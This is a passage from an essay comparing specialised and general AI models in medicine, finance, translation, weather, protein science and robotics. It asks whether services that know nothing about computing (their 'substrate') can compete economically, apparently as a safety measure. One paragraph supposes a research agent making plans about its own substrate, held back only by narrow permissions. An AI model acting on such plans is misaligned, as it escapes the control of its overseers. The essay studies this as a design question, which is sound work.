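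OpenEvidence supplied the questions for this study, ran the survey and paid the physicians. Only about 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among physicians who didn't already have an account, and it fell to 14.1 points on questions from HealthBench. The *Nature Medicine* researchers had drawn their real queries from an organisation's ChatGPT service. Physicians may take different kinds of question to each tool, so each set of questions could favour the system it came from. One physician told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups such as drug doses, and a general model when he wants a second opinion on a tricky case.

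Neither study shows whether a service ignorant of its substrate would be competitive, because the makers of these clinical tools don't publish their base models or training methods. Some clinical products openly rely on other models. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes Doctorina, which combines language models with separate components for clinical reasoning, talking to patients and writing the final answer.

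Comparing a specialist with the model it came from shows more clearly what specialisation adds. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on medical benchmarks and combined each model's results into a win rate against the others. MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, scored 0.50, while Gemma 3 itself scored 0.46. The best general model scored 0.66. Baichuan-M2, a medical model built on an older general one, did slightly worse than a newer general model of similar size on questions with checkable answers, but better on open-ended ones.

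*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* also reports that most medical models did no better than several general ones. It cautions that the models differed in age and scale, so the result doesn't show that medical training is useless. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes an earlier method, Medprompt, that matched or beat medical fine-tuning on standard tests just by prompting a general model.

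Specialized medical models compete better on cost. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, Google's paper on MedGemma, reports that the version with 4 billion weights needed 500 times less computing than the most expensive model in the comparison. Google has an interest in that result, but *From Small to Large* (2026) provides some outside support. In its tests, the same small model beat three of five small models from other developers, and MedGemma 27B beat two larger general models.

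According to Google's paper, MedGemma also does only slightly worse than Gemma on general tests. This suggests that medical training left most of Gemma's other knowledge in place, which is useful to a hospital whose staff ask about more than medicine but not to a developer who wants an ignorant service.

A much smaller model can be enough for a routine job. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model with 0.1 billion weights that sorts patients' messages by what the patients are asking for. It beat a general model and a medical model, each with about 7 billion weights. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because they had fine-tuned only the small model on the hospital's messages. That may not matter to a hospital choosing a system, since it can fine-tune a small model cheaply. The small model was first trained on general Chinese text, so it might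 contain a little information about computers, but it has far less capacity to store such facts than the larger models.

### Finance and translation

BloombergGPT (2023) was trained on 363 billion tokens of financial text along with general text. *InvestPhilBench* (2026) summarises later work as showing that financial training helps a lot with simple tasks, such as judging whether news is positive, but doesn't close the gap with leading general models on complex reasoning. One exception is an earlier study with 804 participants, described in *LLMs4All* (2025), in which two finance models outperformed general ones at giving useful financial insights.

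*BizFinBench.v2* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on questions from real users of financial platforms, such as why a stock had suddenly moved. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) planted 4,123 errors in 973 financial documents, asked models to find them, and scored the models by F1, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms. The table compares the finance results with those from *Medmarks*.

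| Test | Specialist | General model of similar size | Best general model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Medmarks*, win rate | 0.50 (MedGemma 27B) | 0.46 (Gemma 3 27B) | 0.66 (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) |
| *BizFinBench.v2*, accuracy | 35.7% (Dianjin-R1 32B) | 41.3% (Qwen3-32B) | 61.5% (GPT-5) |
| Errors in financial documents, F1 | 15.8% (Dianjin-R1-7B) | 40.0% (Qwen3-8B) | 48.3% (GPT-4o) |

GPT-4o wrote the planted errors, which may have helped it find them. Of the two smaller models on that test, Dianjin-R1-7B scored lower because it was built on an older general model. That older model scored only 9.9%, so the financial training did help, but not enough to match the newer general model. Another finance model built on the same older model scored below it, at 3.2%. Training on the exact task worked better, raising one recent general model's score by 10.7 points.

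He, Gu and colleagues conclude that the base model largely limits how well a specialist model can perform. If so, the maker of a financial service has good reason to start from the newest general model, which will have learned about AI along with everything else. Specialist models aren't always behind, though. In *RealFin* (2026), general models took nearly all the top scores on ordinary finance questions, but finance models took about a fifth of them when the questions left out necessary information. The general models tended to guess instead of recognizing that information was missing.

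In another test, Guo and colleagues had six general models invest simulated money at real market prices. Five lost money. DeepSeek-R1 gained 47%, though its holdings at one point fell 53% from their peak. A simple rule that picked five stocks by their recent momentum gained 102%, with a fall of 57% at one point, and splitting the money equally and rebalancing every week gained 22%. One trading period can't establish which strategy is best, but both rules used only prices, with no information about AI companies, and beat most of the language models.

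General models now dominate the translation contest in which specialists used to compete. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems and 30 language pairs, and professional annotators judged about half of the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, winning in 14 pairs. Most of the 36 entries from participants also used large language models, usually with fine-tuning. Shy-hunyuan-MT, the best system in the category that restricted size and training data, came first in nearly every pair on automatic scores, but people rated it considerably lower than the top systems.

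The 2026 contest seems to show a similar pattern. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranks strong general systems such as GPT 5.5 near the top and small open models near the bottom. This ranking is also automatic, so human judges may still change it.

Cheap translators have better prospects on easy texts. The AI company Cohere designed a translation model with cost in mind, and its report *North Small Translate* (2026) says top systems have mostly solved an older test set. If several systems translate a delivery note equally well, *L* is close to zero and the cheapest one should win. Cohere has a product to promote, but this reasoning doesn't depend on Cohere's scores.

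Competition between specialised and general coding models would be weak evidence about whether services can stay ignorant of their substrate. A specialised coding model still has to know how software works, so its success wouldn't show that a service without that knowledge can compete.

### Models that never read the web

Models of weather, proteins and genomes are much better candidates, because many of them learn from measurements rather than human writing. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from about four decades of weather records. It could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one specialised chip and beat the leading conventional system on most measures. AlphaFold 2 learned from protein sequences and structures, and genome models learn from DNA.

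For these tasks, the performance loss *L* can be negative, because the narrow model does the job better than a chatbot would. The narrow model can therefore survive even if nobody values its ignorance, which results from its training data. GraphCast's data, however, came partly from a conventional weather program that filled the gaps between observations, so the model may have picked up traces of how that program works. The data don't describe the chips that run GraphCast or the people who check its forecasts.

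Robotics has moved towards general models. Google DeepMind built RT-2, a 2023 robot-control model, on models that had learned from images and text on the web, and trained it to output movements in the same format as words. The web data helped the robot follow instructions involving objects and ideas that its robot training hadn't covered. Gemini Robotics, from 2025, also builds on a general model. This approach is very useful for a household robot that takes spoken requests, but it adds very little to a welding arm that repeats one movement, which can keep a controller with no language training.

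In science, a language model can also use narrow models as tools. A research agent might read papers, choose a protein to study and call a structure-prediction model for one step. The structure model remains ignorant of its substrate, but the agent knows about computers and decides what to do with the prediction. Its role is much like that of Ngo's overseer. Using ignorant tools doesn't stop the agent from making plans about its own substrate, although narrow permissions may stop it from carrying them out.

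Ordinary agent systems can save money by having a large model plan the work and small ones do the routine steps. The paper on Doctorina cites an evaluation in which clinical agents were modestly more accurate than plain language models but used more than ten times as many tokens. The cost of those tokens gives a hospital good reason to sort messages with a tiny classifier instead. Such savings could keep many ignorant components in use, even if the system as a whole is not ignorant.

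### Which tasks need knowledge of computing

A task's need for facts about computing affects the size of *L*, whatever model a company starts from.

| Need for facts about computing | Examples | Cost of leaving them out |
|---|---|---|
| None | Weather forecasting, protein structure, route planning | Little or nothing |
| Some requests | Translation, medical advice, financial analysis | Mistakes on those requests |
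| Nearly every request | Coding, IT support, AI research | The service can't do its job |

A financial analysis service may need to know about AI even when its task seems unrelated. It can value a bakery chain without knowing about graphics chips, but to value a chipmaker it has to know what the chips do, who buys them and how quickly they become obsolete, which means learning about the AI industry. A medical advice service needs less of this knowledge, though a doctor may ask it whether to trust a program that reads X-rays.

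A company could handle the occasional request about computing by sending it to a general model. Suppose 3% of a translator's texts concern AI, and a simple word search outside the translator can find most of them. The company then pays the general model's price only for those texts, and the ignorant translator handles the rest. But the search will miss some texts about AI, and a customer who wants consistent terminology may not want work from two systems.

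Demand for coding makes this arrangement harder to sustain. A developer that sells a coding agent has to train a model that knows a lot about computing, and it can then offer translation from the same model at little extra cost. An ignorant translator of comparable quality may need a separate pretraining run. Filtering the data costs little, but the company would still have to pay for the run.

Services such as translation, medical advice and customer service might share one filtered model, spreading *F* over many more tasks. It would still be a general model in Drexler's sense, adapted to each job, but it would know much less about its substrate. It would survive only if its customers valued that ignorance enough, or saved enough elsewhere, to pay for keeping a second general model up to date.
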